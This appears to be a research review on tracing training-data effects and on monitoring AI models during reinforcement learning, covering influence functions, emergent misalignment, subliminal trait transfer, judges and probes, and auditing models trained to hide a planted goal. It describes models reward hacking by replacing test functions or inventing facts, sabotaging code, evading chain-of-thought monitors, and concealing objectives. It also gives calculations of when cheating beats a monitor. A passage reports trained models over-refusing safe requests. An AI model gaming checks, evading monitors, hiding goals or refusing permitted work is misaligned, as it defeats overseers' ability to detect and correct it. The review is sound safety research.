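Feature names need checking before anyone uses them to filter data. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a manual inspection of 200 random features from one sparse autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the texts that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent theme. Of the other 45, only 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate published description. Other autoencoders may be better, but anyone planning to delete every example that activates a "flattery" feature should read some of them first.

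### Influence functions

The most direct way to find out what one training example does is to train the model again without it. That is far too expensive to repeat for every example, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains how influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the answer instead. They give the effect of slightly increasing the weight of one example z:

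I(z) = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Here θ̂ is the trained model's weights. L(z, θ̂) is the loss on the training example z, and its gradient ∇L lists how that loss would change with each weight. φ is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, usually the loss on a query such as a harmful answer to a test question. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse amplifies changes to the weights that barely increase the overall loss.

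For a model with two weights, let the query gradient be (0.3, 0.4), the training gradient (0.2, −0.1), and H a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 0.5. The influence is −(0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 × −0.1) = 0.05. Giving the example more weight therefore raises the loss on the query, which makes the harmful answer less likely. Without H, the result would be −(0.06 − 0.04) = −0.02, and the example would appear to lower the loss.

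Nobody can calculate H for a large model. With 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Kowal and colleagues use EK-FAC, which treats layers separately and approximates each layer's part of H with much smaller matrices. Another method, TracIn, leaves H out. At each of several saved checkpoints, it multiplies the gradients of the training example and the query and scales the product by the learning rate, then it adds up the results. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies this method to reinforcement learning, where the training examples are the model's own attempts at a task.

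Ordinary influence functions often favour examples that share words with the query. When Kowal and colleagues traced an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, the highest-ranked groups of training data concerned legal terms, tax relief and food. Their alternative, Concept Influence, replaces the gradient of the query loss with the gradient of a persona vector's activation. For the same answer, it ranked data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime highest. It also outperformed ordinary influence functions across the four flawed datasets. Training on only the most influential insecure-code examples gave an "evil" score about ten times higher than training on all the insecure-code data, which gave a score near 1.

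This accuracy takes more computing time. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time needed to approximate H, while projection difference took 142 seconds and the Vector Filter took 57. Kowal and colleagues also derive projection difference from Concept Influence by treating H and another matrix as if they had no effect. Projection difference is therefore a rough version of Concept Influence, which helps explain why it fails on data that doesn't resemble the trait.

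Other researchers question what high influence scores show. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the examples. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that tests on pretraining data haven't verified that high-scoring examples contain the property of interest, and that an example can score highly because of something that occurs alongside that property. Retraining, as Kowal and colleagues did, answers the first objection well, but they did it only for small fine-tuning datasets. The formula also uses a trained model's weights, so it is better suited to tracing a trait that has already appeared than to forecasting one.

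### Narrow data with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on narrowly flawed data, such as insecure code, could make it misbehave on unrelated questions. This is a serious problem for anyone who screens data by topic, because a reviewer looking for malice or deception has no obvious reason to remove a program with a security hole. Later work found internal "persona" features that distinguish the misaligned models from their originals, which suggests that the training strengthens a general character as well as a coding habit.

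The effect is less universal than it first seemed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one replication that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes, and another that found rates well under 1%. The outcome depends partly on the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted differences in alignment scores after fine-tuning from activations on the evaluation questions before fine-tuning.

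Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well such failures can be predicted. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure with multiple-choice questions. For each combination of model, dataset and failure, a forecaster estimated the probability that training would cause a significant increase in that failure. In their best system, an AI auditor samples 100–200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any corrupting patterns. A second step scores how coherently the data pushes towards each failure. A simple regression then combines the score for the failure in question, how often that failure usually emerges, the highest score for any failure, and the model's rate of failure before training.

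The system reached an AUROC of 0.801 on five stronger models and datasets that it hadn't seen. This is the probability that a case where the failure emerged received a higher forecast than one where it didn't, and guessing gives 0.5. Frontier models that simply read 100 examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models forecasting the effect on themselves scored 0.448, which is worrying for self-training, although Chen and colleagues note that these models were weaker than the other forecasters.

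The improvement is smaller when measured on the predicted probabilities. About 22% of the test cases showed an increase, so forecasting 22% for every case would give an average squared error of 0.172. The system's error was 0.134.

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to filter examples out of UltraChat, a real collection of conversations. On the multiple-choice test, this filter produced the smallest increase in misalignment, or tied for it, in all four models tested. But its advantage over deleting the same number of examples at random was mixed. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without it, and the error bars overlapped. The forecasts can therefore help a developer decide which datasets to examine or test first, but they can't yet replace testing the trained model. They also cover only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000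 examples at a time, not reinforcement learning.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can pass on a trait even when it has no visible flaw. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, had it produce unrelated material such as number sequences, and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. A student model trained on the remaining material still acquired the trait.

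van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They made each teacher by telling a model in its system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that it loved a certain animal or person. The teacher then continued 30,000 number sequences. After filtering, they kept 10,000 and trained a fresh copy of the same model on them, with five random seeds. A control student trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

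The control version of Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while a student trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured Trump named him in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Qwen also became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. The effect still appeared, more weakly, when the teachers wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

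A simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from control sequences, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.5. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found a stronger trace in small Pythia models. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often each first number appeared, these still produced 40–92% of the original transfer, compared with 5–36% in OLMo models. A frequency count might therefore reveal that some teachers are unusual, but it wouldn't identify the trait.

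The starting model's activations may be more informative. *Alignment Forecasting* describes a method that averages the model's internal representations of a dataset and adds that average to the model's activations as it answers test questions. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), the method predicted that Qwen2.5-32B would show a hidden preference for pandas in 23.2% of answers after training. This was far below the actual 63.4%, but keyword and meaning-based checks both predicted 0%. For another model, Gemma 3 12B, the forecast took 708 seconds of computing time, while training took 7,371.

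This can work perhaps because a system prompt acts much like a steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers found that students learn a vector aligned with the teacher's. Most of the signal has also been found to sit at a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would choose different continuations. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that students can also pick up neighbouring traits. A test for the teacher's exact trait may therefore miss part of the change.

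### Why imitation moves a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about subliminal learning. In the theorem, the teacher and student start with the same weights θ₀, and the teacher takes one small training step on some loss L_T. If the student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's outputs, that step cannot move it away from the teacher, as measured by L_T. This holds for any inputs, including ones unrelated to what the teacher learned.

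A short calculation for squared error shows why. Let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with each weight. For a small step, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by JΔ_T. The student still gives the original output, so this difference is exactly the error it has to reduce. Gradient descent with step size α changes its weights by

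Δ_S = αJᵀJΔ_T

and the overlap between the two changes is

Δ_S · Δ_T = α‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a square, so it can't be negative. The teacher's step reduced L_T, so any student step that overlaps with it also reduces L_T, at least for small steps.

For example, if one output has J = (1, 2) and the teacher has moved by (0.3, 0.1), the output changes by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. With α = 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.10). The dot product of the student's and teacher's moves is 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.025, which is positive even though the moves point in different directions.

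The calculation needs the same J for both models, which is why the shared starting point matters. It doesn't determine how far the student will move, and the overlap can be zero. It also doesn't cover thousands of large steps, so the theorem explains why the effect is possible but doesn't predict its size.

### How much the shared starting point matters

The theorem shows that a shared start is sufficient for some movement towards the teacher, but not that it is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is necessary, because a student needs the same internal structures to turn patterns in the numbers back into the same preference. Tang and colleagues found that it is not necessary, by training students on number sequences from many Pythia teachers and counting how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control.

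| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect therefore does not require a shared starting point, but it is usually tiny without one. The strongest transfers between different models often took such long training that the students' general language ability suffered.

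The pattern was different in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. Traits passed between different models, and teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Filtering the text also missed much of the signal, because the teacher's probabilities still covered animal names although the text mentioned no animals. Removing those names from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. A monitor that checks only the text therefore misses part of the training data.

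It is also unclear how much the effect depends on the type of fine-tuning. Some researchers have called it an artefact of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights. Tang and colleagues did observe it when they trained all the weights, but only in a model with 160 million of them.

Self-training can repeat the process many times. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B to love owls, then used each as the teacher for a chain of ten generations. Every generation was a fresh copy of the original model trained only on numbers generated by the previous one. When asked about choosing an animal, the teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. A measure based on activations fell more slowly, to about 58% of the teachers' level.

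When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the activation measure stayed positive for every question. They then steered the original model using the difference in activations between each tenth-generation student and the original. This made the original mention owls even without the system prompt. A behavioural test under the wrong conditions could therefore miss a trait the model still has. However, the activation measure required the teachers, so it couldn't have found an unknown trait.

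### When the data is the model's own output

Self-training often meets the theorem's condition that teacher and student share a starting point. This happens when a model writes data and developers train a fresh copy of its starting checkpoint on that data. The Athanor agents did something similar when they trained models on text from earlier checkpoints of the same base model. If training instead continues from the current weights, teacher and student are the same model, so the student has no difference to imitate.

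The projection difference then also changes meaning. This is an inference from the formula, and no one has measured it in a self-training run. Suppose a model answers some prompts at its normal settings and trains on all its answers. The training answers y and the natural answers y′ come from the same distribution, so the average projection difference is zero apart from sampling noise. The expected first update is also zero, because ∇log π(y | x) averages to zero over a model's own outputs. Kowal and colleagues make the related point that data resembling the model's own output should have little effect.

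A signal appears once something selects among the outputs. If s is an answer's projection onto a persona vector and w is the probability that a filter keeps it, the projection difference for the kept answers is

D = Cov(w, s) / E[w]

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the filter tends to keep answers that show more of the trait. Say a model writes 100 answers, of which 20 are flattering and score 0.8, and 80 score 0.1. The mean is 0.24. A filter based on user ratings keeps 15 of the flattering answers and 30 of the others, and the mean of those is 0.33. Every answer came from the model itself, but the kept set pushes it towards flattery by 0.09. In reinforcement learning, the reward plays the role of the filter. From Bhalla and colleagues' formula, one can derive that a weak reward changes the mean projection by about Cov(r, s)/β.

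A monitor should compare the kept or rewarded answers with all the answers to the same prompts. This requires storing the discarded answers and training with the same prompts that were used to generate the data. In van der Weijden and colleagues' work, the teachers were the same model as the students except for one added instruction, and removing that instruction from the data before training the students on it was enough to transfer a preference.

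Experiments on repeated self-training fit this account reasonably well. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on the previous one's outputs. Under supervised fine-tuning, the traits mostly persisted or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, the trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. The examples of growth the paper highlights came from very small datasets, and in one case raising the number of documents from 30 to 50 stopped it. We would expect this if chance differences between samples caused the growth.

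The traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues trained each model to prefer the latest version's answers to the original model's, and continued each round from the current weights. When they kept the same preference but restarted from the original weights each round, the growth mostly disappeared. So selection matters, but so does whether its effects can build up from one round to the next.

The covariance measure can detect only traits that vary among the answers. There is no obvious reason why the correct answers that Absolute Zero rewarded would show more willingness to help with malware than the wrong ones. A persona vector for that willingness would probably have shown no difference between the two groups, yet one of the coder models almost stopped refusing malware requests.

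## Monitors that run during reinforcement learning

A monitor that runs during training can inspect the model's attempts, the reward for each one and the activations behind it, none of which exist before training starts. People can't read every attempt. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on 256 attempts per update for up to 400 updates, or at most about 100,000 attempts per run. Developers therefore use automatic monitors to score the attempts and have people examine the suspicious ones.

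Most of the monitors below look for reward hacking, and one reason to catch it early is that it may lead to other kinds of misbehavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to sabotage code and cooperate with malicious users, which the training had never rewarded. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent, so a chat-only test would have missed the problem. Because the model was told about the cheats in advance, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in an ordinary run.

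### A language model that reads transcripts

The simplest monitor is a second language model, often called a judge. Wong and colleagues gave their judge an attempt at a task, an explanation of how the task was scored and a general description of reward hacking, then asked it to rate the attempt from 0 to 10. They didn't mention the actual loophole, since a developer usually wouldn't know about it. They counted any rating above a threshold as a detection, and aimed to set the threshold so that the judge would flag about 5% of honest attempts.

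On a test set from before training, the main judge, Qwen3 235B, caught 67% of the hacks and flagged 3.5% of the honest attempts. If 50 of 1,000 attempts early in a run are hacks, the judge would flag about 34 hacks and 33 honest attempts, so about half of its alarms would be false. That is manageable when a person reviews the alarms, but it matters more when every alarm automatically changes the model's weights.

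In an influential early test, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor reading a coding agent's chain of thought detected reward hacking better than one given only the agent's actions (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025).

Results like this may overstate how well monitors detect habits that nobody asked for. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book, and added an irrelevant detail, such as criticism of one airline's labour practices. In one version, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so, while in the other, the user only mentioned the detail in passing. For each case in which the model changed its answer, they asked a monitor based on GPT-5 whether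 the detail had played a role.

Although the monitor was given the exact detail to look for, it recognised the detail's influence in only 16% of cases when the user had mentioned it in passing, compared with 62% when the model had instructions to hide it. Models tended to repeat those instructions in their reasoning, which made the influence easier to detect. A habit acquired in training is more like the passing mention, because the model has no instruction to repeat.

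The gap depends heavily on the task. When models chose a software library for a coding job, the monitor detected the influence in 93% of cases after a passing mention and 94% after an explicit instruction. Detection on the everyday choices also rose, from 12% to 51%, when models had to reason their way to the detail. For this test, Duzan and Stickland split some facts into long chains, so that a model had to connect several companies before it could link an airline to a scandal.

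Duzan and Stickland also tried the monitor on checkpoints that other researchers had saved while reinforcement learning was teaching models to reward hack. For OLMo, an open model, detection got worse as training went on. They call this exploration preliminary, and it covered only the coding tasks, so the result is a reason to repeat the measurement but not evidence of a general decline.

### Activations scored token by token

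A probe can score an attempt while the model is still writing it. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built one from sparse-autoencoder features in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a collection of answers that exploit the way they are scored. They recorded activations from the last four layers of both copies, trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, and fitted a linear classifier to the features to predict which copy had produced a token.

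For a new response, the classifier gives every token a probability of reward hacking at each layer. The monitor averages these over the tokens and then over the layers, and flags the response if the result is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on further copies of Qwen, Llama and Falcon models, trained on mixtures in which 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the examples were hacks. On direct answers, its F1 scores against GPT-4o's labels were between 0.76 and 0.95, even though the classifier was trained only on the two extremes. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal in Llama was strongest early on and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that used only the last few tokens would therefore work better on Qwen than on Llama.

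These results are encouraging, but the classifier learned to distinguish two fine-tuned models that may differ in style as well as honesty, so some of its success may come from recognising the style of the training data. Wilhelm and colleagues tested only finished models, so they didn't show whether the classifier would stay accurate during a live training run.

How a monitor combines its token scores also affects which responses it flags. If one token in a response of 100 scores 0.99 and the others score 0.2, the average is 0.21, and a monitor that uses the average passes the response. A monitor that uses the highest score would flag it, but would also raise more false alarms on long responses, because they have more chances for a stray high score.

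### Patterns across many transcripts

All of these monitors check for things chosen in advance. To find unexpected habits, researchers can apply a sparse autoencoder to transcripts from different stages of training, see which features became more or less active, and have a language model group and describe them.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026) applied sparse autoencoders and language-model summaries to agents that trained by playing Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The analysis found role-playing, switches between languages and bugs in the training environment. A developer tracking only the game score would have had no reason to build a probe for any of these. However, the paper's user studies found that some features that looked helpful were worse than useless to people, as were most of the language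 model's hypotheses. A plausible description of a change therefore needs testing on new transcripts before anyone acts on it.

Wong and colleagues used a similar procedure that needs only the text. An AI agent compared attempts from around the time hacking rose sharply with attempts from honest runs, and proposed attributes that seemed distinctive. The agent then merged duplicates, people removed trivial or unreasonable attributes, and another model marked which attempts had each remaining attribute. Wong and colleagues used the list to study the judge's mistakes. Of 70 attributes and text measures, 37 correlated with the judge's accuracy at the usual significance level, compared with the three or four expected by chance. But each correlation was small, and attempts from the same run aren't independent, so the list is better for suggesting what to investigate than for building a detector.

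### Observing a run or changing it

Developers can use a monitor only to observe a run. If it raises an alarm, they can stop the run, return to an earlier checkpoint and close the loophole. The training code can also use the monitor's output directly, either by subtracting a penalty from the reward or by discarding suspicious attempts before the update, a method Wong and colleagues call screening.

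Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable. Baker and colleagues found this when they added a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward. Some developers therefore hide the model's reasoning from the graders.

The line between the two uses is less clear in practice. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who adjust rewards or settings in response to observed hacks also put indirect pressure on the monitor. An agent running the training could apply this pressure much faster. If it changes the settings and starts again each time the monitor raises an alarm, it will eventually keep a run that the monitor didn't flag, either because the model is honest or because the monitor missed something.

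A second monitor that never affects training can be a safeguard if it is different enough from the first. When Wong and colleagues trained models against a Qwen3 235B judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs. Three other judges not used in the training lost between 30% and 34% on the same attempts. Wong and colleagues suggest that the judges or their prompts may have been too weak, but on this evidence, a different company's model isn't automatically an independent check.

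### Penalties in three training environments

Wong and colleagues tested which uses of a monitor work best. They built three environments in which Qwen3-4B learned to reward hack without prompting or preparatory fine-tuning. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the data. The model answered without a chain of thought, so the judges received only its answers.

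| Task | Intended reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles | The model could replace the test function with its own |
| Medical questions | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer | A wrong answer earned 0.5 if it agreed with the patient's own suggestion |
| Short biographies | Equal credit for the number of facts, their accuracy and the writing | The number of facts counted double, so inventing them paid |

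Wong and colleagues worked mostly on programming problems. They counted a run as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct answers, or if the model's success rate fell below half of its original level. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard problems met this definition. Most runs still met it when the team subtracted 3.0 from the reward of every attempt that a judge or probe flagged.

The monitors' accuracy before training was a poor guide to how useful they would be. On the test set, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had accuracies of 85.2% and 85.7% as judges, and both caught about 67% of hacks. Yet models trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of new problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting a judge reason before it gave a score improved Qwen3 235B's accuracy at the end of training but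 reduced GLM 5.1's.

### When cheating pays

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy flags 90% of hacks and 10% of everything else. A successful hack earns a reward of 3.5 because it passes the replaced tests and compiles. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the hack still earns 0.8 on average.

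An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking usually took off. It earned 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 on average, and a 10% chance of a false alarm costs 0.3, which leaves 1.25. Honest attempts therefore pay better. (Wong and colleagues describe the false alarms as affecting 10% of correct attempts, but that would give about 1.45. Their figure of 1.25 requires false alarms on 10% of all honest attempts, including failed ones.)

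The same calculation shows how accurate such a monitor must be. If its accuracy is a and honest attempts succeed with probability p, a hack is worth 3.5 − 3a and an honest attempt is worth 0.5 + 3p − 3(1 − a). The honest attempt is worth more when

a > 1 − p/2

The monitor has to be more accurate when problems are harder. At a success rate of 50%, it has to be more than 75% accurate, at 35% more than 82.5%, and at 20% more than 90%.

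This also helps explain why the real monitors did badly. The Qwen3 235B judge was 86% accurate, but mostly because it rarely flagged honest work. At its actual detection and false-alarm rates, a hack was worth about 1.48 and an honest attempt 1.45, so the penalty left the two nearly equal. The probe, which was trained on unrelated data to detect deception, caught just 51% of hacks. With that probe, a hack was worth 1.97 and an honest attempt 1.26.

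But detection rates don't fully explain the results. With a simulated 70%-accurate monitor, a hack is worth 1.40 and an honest attempt only 0.65, which ought to encourage cheating more than the judge did. Yet in the experiment, this monitor matched or outperformed the real ones. Wong and colleagues conclude that it matters whether a monitor's errors follow a pattern. Real monitors tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake, which gives training something consistent to exploit that random errors don't. They recommend evaluating whether a monitor stays effective during training, as well as how accurate it is beforehand.

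### How strongly to intervene

Small or rare penalties did not stop the hacking. Larger and more frequent ones suppressed it better, but they also trained the model more strongly to satisfy the monitor. In the most extreme case, Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, and 40% of the runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

Screening puts less pressure on the monitor because a discarded attempt contributes neither reward nor penalty. When Wong and colleagues used the probe this way, training didn't distort its readings, although in some runs the model still hacked by exploiting mistakes the probe had made from the start. Screening with judges instead of the probe brought no benefit.

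A probe trained on examples from the same environment did much better. Wong and colleagues trained one on the outputs of three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with a penalty based on the probe. The model didn't turn to hacking in any of the repeated runs, and the probe's readings stayed stable. On seven new seeds, the probe also suppressed hacking, but its readings shifted by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a low rate of hacking didn't guarantee that the monitor was still reliable.

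Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When Wong and colleagues replaced the standard problems with the easiest ones available, the share of unmonitored runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 updates later on average. One explanation is that a model that often solves problems without hacking gets plenty of reward for doing so before it finds the loophole.

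They then applied these lessons to the other two environments by lowering the thresholds to catch more hacks, using easier problems, and choosing either a stronger judge or screening with a probe. In the medical task, this reduced hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of invented biographies before training but caught only about 30% of those that appeared during training.

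These gains are useful, but Wong and colleagues found no intervention that fully removed reward hacking without reducing performance. They also knew each loophole, so they could label every attempt correctly. A developer who knew the loopholes in a real environment would normally fix them.

### Two ways to lower a probe's score

Fel and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, looked more closely at how a probe's score enters training. Suppose that y is the model's response to a prompt x, s is the probe's score for it, and the training code tries to lower the average score. The probe reads activations, so s depends on the model's weights as well as on the text. The gradient then has two terms, shown here for a response scored once:

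∇E[s] = E[s · ∇log π(y | x)] + E[∇s]

The first term makes responses with high scores less likely. The second changes the activations so that the same response receives a lower score.

If a model opens a forbidden file half the time, and the probe gives 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the average score is 0.5. Training could reduce the average to 0.1 by making the model open the file only 10% of the time. It could also leave the behaviour unchanged and reduce the probe's reading from 1 to 0.2 when the model opens the file. The average would be 0.1 in both cases, so the penalty would look equally successful.

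Developers can remove the second term by treating the score as a fixed number when they calculate the update. This stops the update from directly optimizing the probe's reading, but the activations can still change, so the probe can still go out of date. A stricter option is to have a separate, frozen model read the text and supply the score.

Fel and colleagues compared these options in the answer-file experiment described earlier, in which Qwen3.5-9B had to reach a target number by arithmetic. The forbidden file contained the target, which was also always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt, so the model could earn full reward by opening the file or by noticing the pattern. Under ordinary reward training, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

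To discourage this, Fel and colleagues took the probe's highest reading in each attempt and compared it with the highest readings from other attempts at the same puzzle. If these readings average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, an attempt with a reading of 2.0 is two standard deviations above average. With a penalty strength of 0.4, its reward falls by 0.8, while the reward for an attempt with a reading of 0.5 rises by 0.4.

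All versions of the penalty nearly eliminated use of the file, and by the end the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles without it. The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file, which the trained models opened in at most 0.4% of cases. Simply discarding attempts that opened the file worked in only one run out of three.

The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, was 0.98 at the start. After 150 updates, it had fallen to 0.57, little better than guessing, in the version where the gradient could pass through the score, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 in the others. Someone watching only the behaviour wouldn't have detected the larger drop.

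### Five levels of monitoring

An old probe can fail even though the model still represents the concept. To distinguish this from cases where the model no longer represents it, Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, each keeping less of the original probe than the one before.

| Level | Monitor used after training | What may differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | Nothing |
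| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The direction it reads |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe at the same layer | The direction and the type of probe |
| 4 | A probe at another layer | The layer as well |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | Everything |

If the first level fails and the second succeeds, the developer needs to refit the probe. If only the fifth level succeeds, another model can recognise the behaviour from the text, but this provides little evidence about what the trained model represents.

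Refitting worked well in most of the experiments. In the answer-file runs, a new linear probe reached 0.97–0.98 at every checkpoint, including those where the original had almost stopped working. In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues trained Mistral and Llama models to avoid harmful answers. When the gradient passed through the score, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while a refitted probe reached 0.84–0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, a new probe still worked, but the original had fallen to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones.

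A linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear probe detects. Fel and colleagues used a linear method to erase information about the background from one layer of an image model. The original and refitted linear probes then scored 0.44 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98.

A working probe also doesn't guarantee useful behaviour. In the harmfulness experiment, training on a score from a frozen model kept the original probe at 0.84–0.85 and reduced harmful answers far more than training through the probe did. But the models refused 14–20% of safe requests, and longer training produced repeated refusals and long moralising passages. The monitor didn't flag these outputs because they also received low harmfulness scores.

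The evidence for refitting has three limits. Fel and colleagues tested the probes by running existing texts through each new checkpoint, and in the answer-file experiment the starting model had written those texts. This shows whether a checkpoint still distinguishes the old examples, but a new kind of cheating might look different. Refitting also requires labelled examples, so it can only restore a monitor for a behaviour that is already known. Finally, the harmfulness results come from one random seed per setting.

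### Why the two studies reached different results

In most of Wong and colleagues' runs, the model got around their first monitors, while Fel and colleagues almost eliminated the unwanted behaviour. Much of the difference comes from the data used to train the probes. Fel and colleagues trained one of their probes on examples of the forbidden action in the same environment, whereas Wong and colleagues trained their main probe on unrelated data. When Wong and colleagues also used examples from the environment, their probe suppressed hacking too.

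The tasks differed as well. Opening a forbidden file is a single, well-defined action that a probe can learn to recognise. Solving the number puzzles honestly was also easy to learn once the model noticed the pattern, whereas Qwen3-4B solved only about a third of its programming problems at the point when hacking usually began to rise sharply. By the earlier calculation, monitoring was much harder in the programming task.

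The studies disagree more about what happens to a probe when developers block the gradient through its score. Wong and colleagues used ordinary penalties without that gradient, and their main probe's readings still shifted by 0.24 on average. Fel and colleagues describe the original probe as largely reliable under these conditions, although its balanced accuracy fell by about 0.1 in the answer-file runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures the probe's score on the model's own hacks and the second measures how well the probe separates old examples. The safest assumption is that blocking the gradient slows the damage but doesn't prevent it.

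With little extra work, a developer could check during a live run whether a probe still works and whether its labelled transcripts cover what the model now does. At each checkpoint, they would run a fixed set of labelled transcripts through the model, score them with the original probe, and fit a new probe to them. They would also hand-label a random sample of the model's latest attempts, including ones that no monitor had flagged. If the new probe does well on the fixed set but badly on the latest attempts, the model is probably doing something that the fixed set doesn't cover.

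## Auditing tests on models with a planted goal

Most of the monitors covered so far look for behaviour that researchers can already describe. After a self-training run, a developer may have to search for a trait without knowing what it is or whether it exists. An ordinary model is a poor test of a method for this kind of search, because nobody can be sure whether the method's findings are right or whether it missed a trait when it finds nothing.

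Auditing games avoid this problem because the team that planted the trait can check whether the auditors' answer is right. The team often also trains the model to deny having the trait.

### A model that exploits its graders

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known target in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model does whatever it believes reward models will score highly. (A reward model is a network that scores answers during reinforcement learning, in place of human raters.)

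*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired this goal. The model first trained on text that included synthetic documents about an invented research paper attributed to Oxford. The invented paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to work out that the model knows it is exploiting errors in reward models, not just notice individual preferences such as the one for chocolate.

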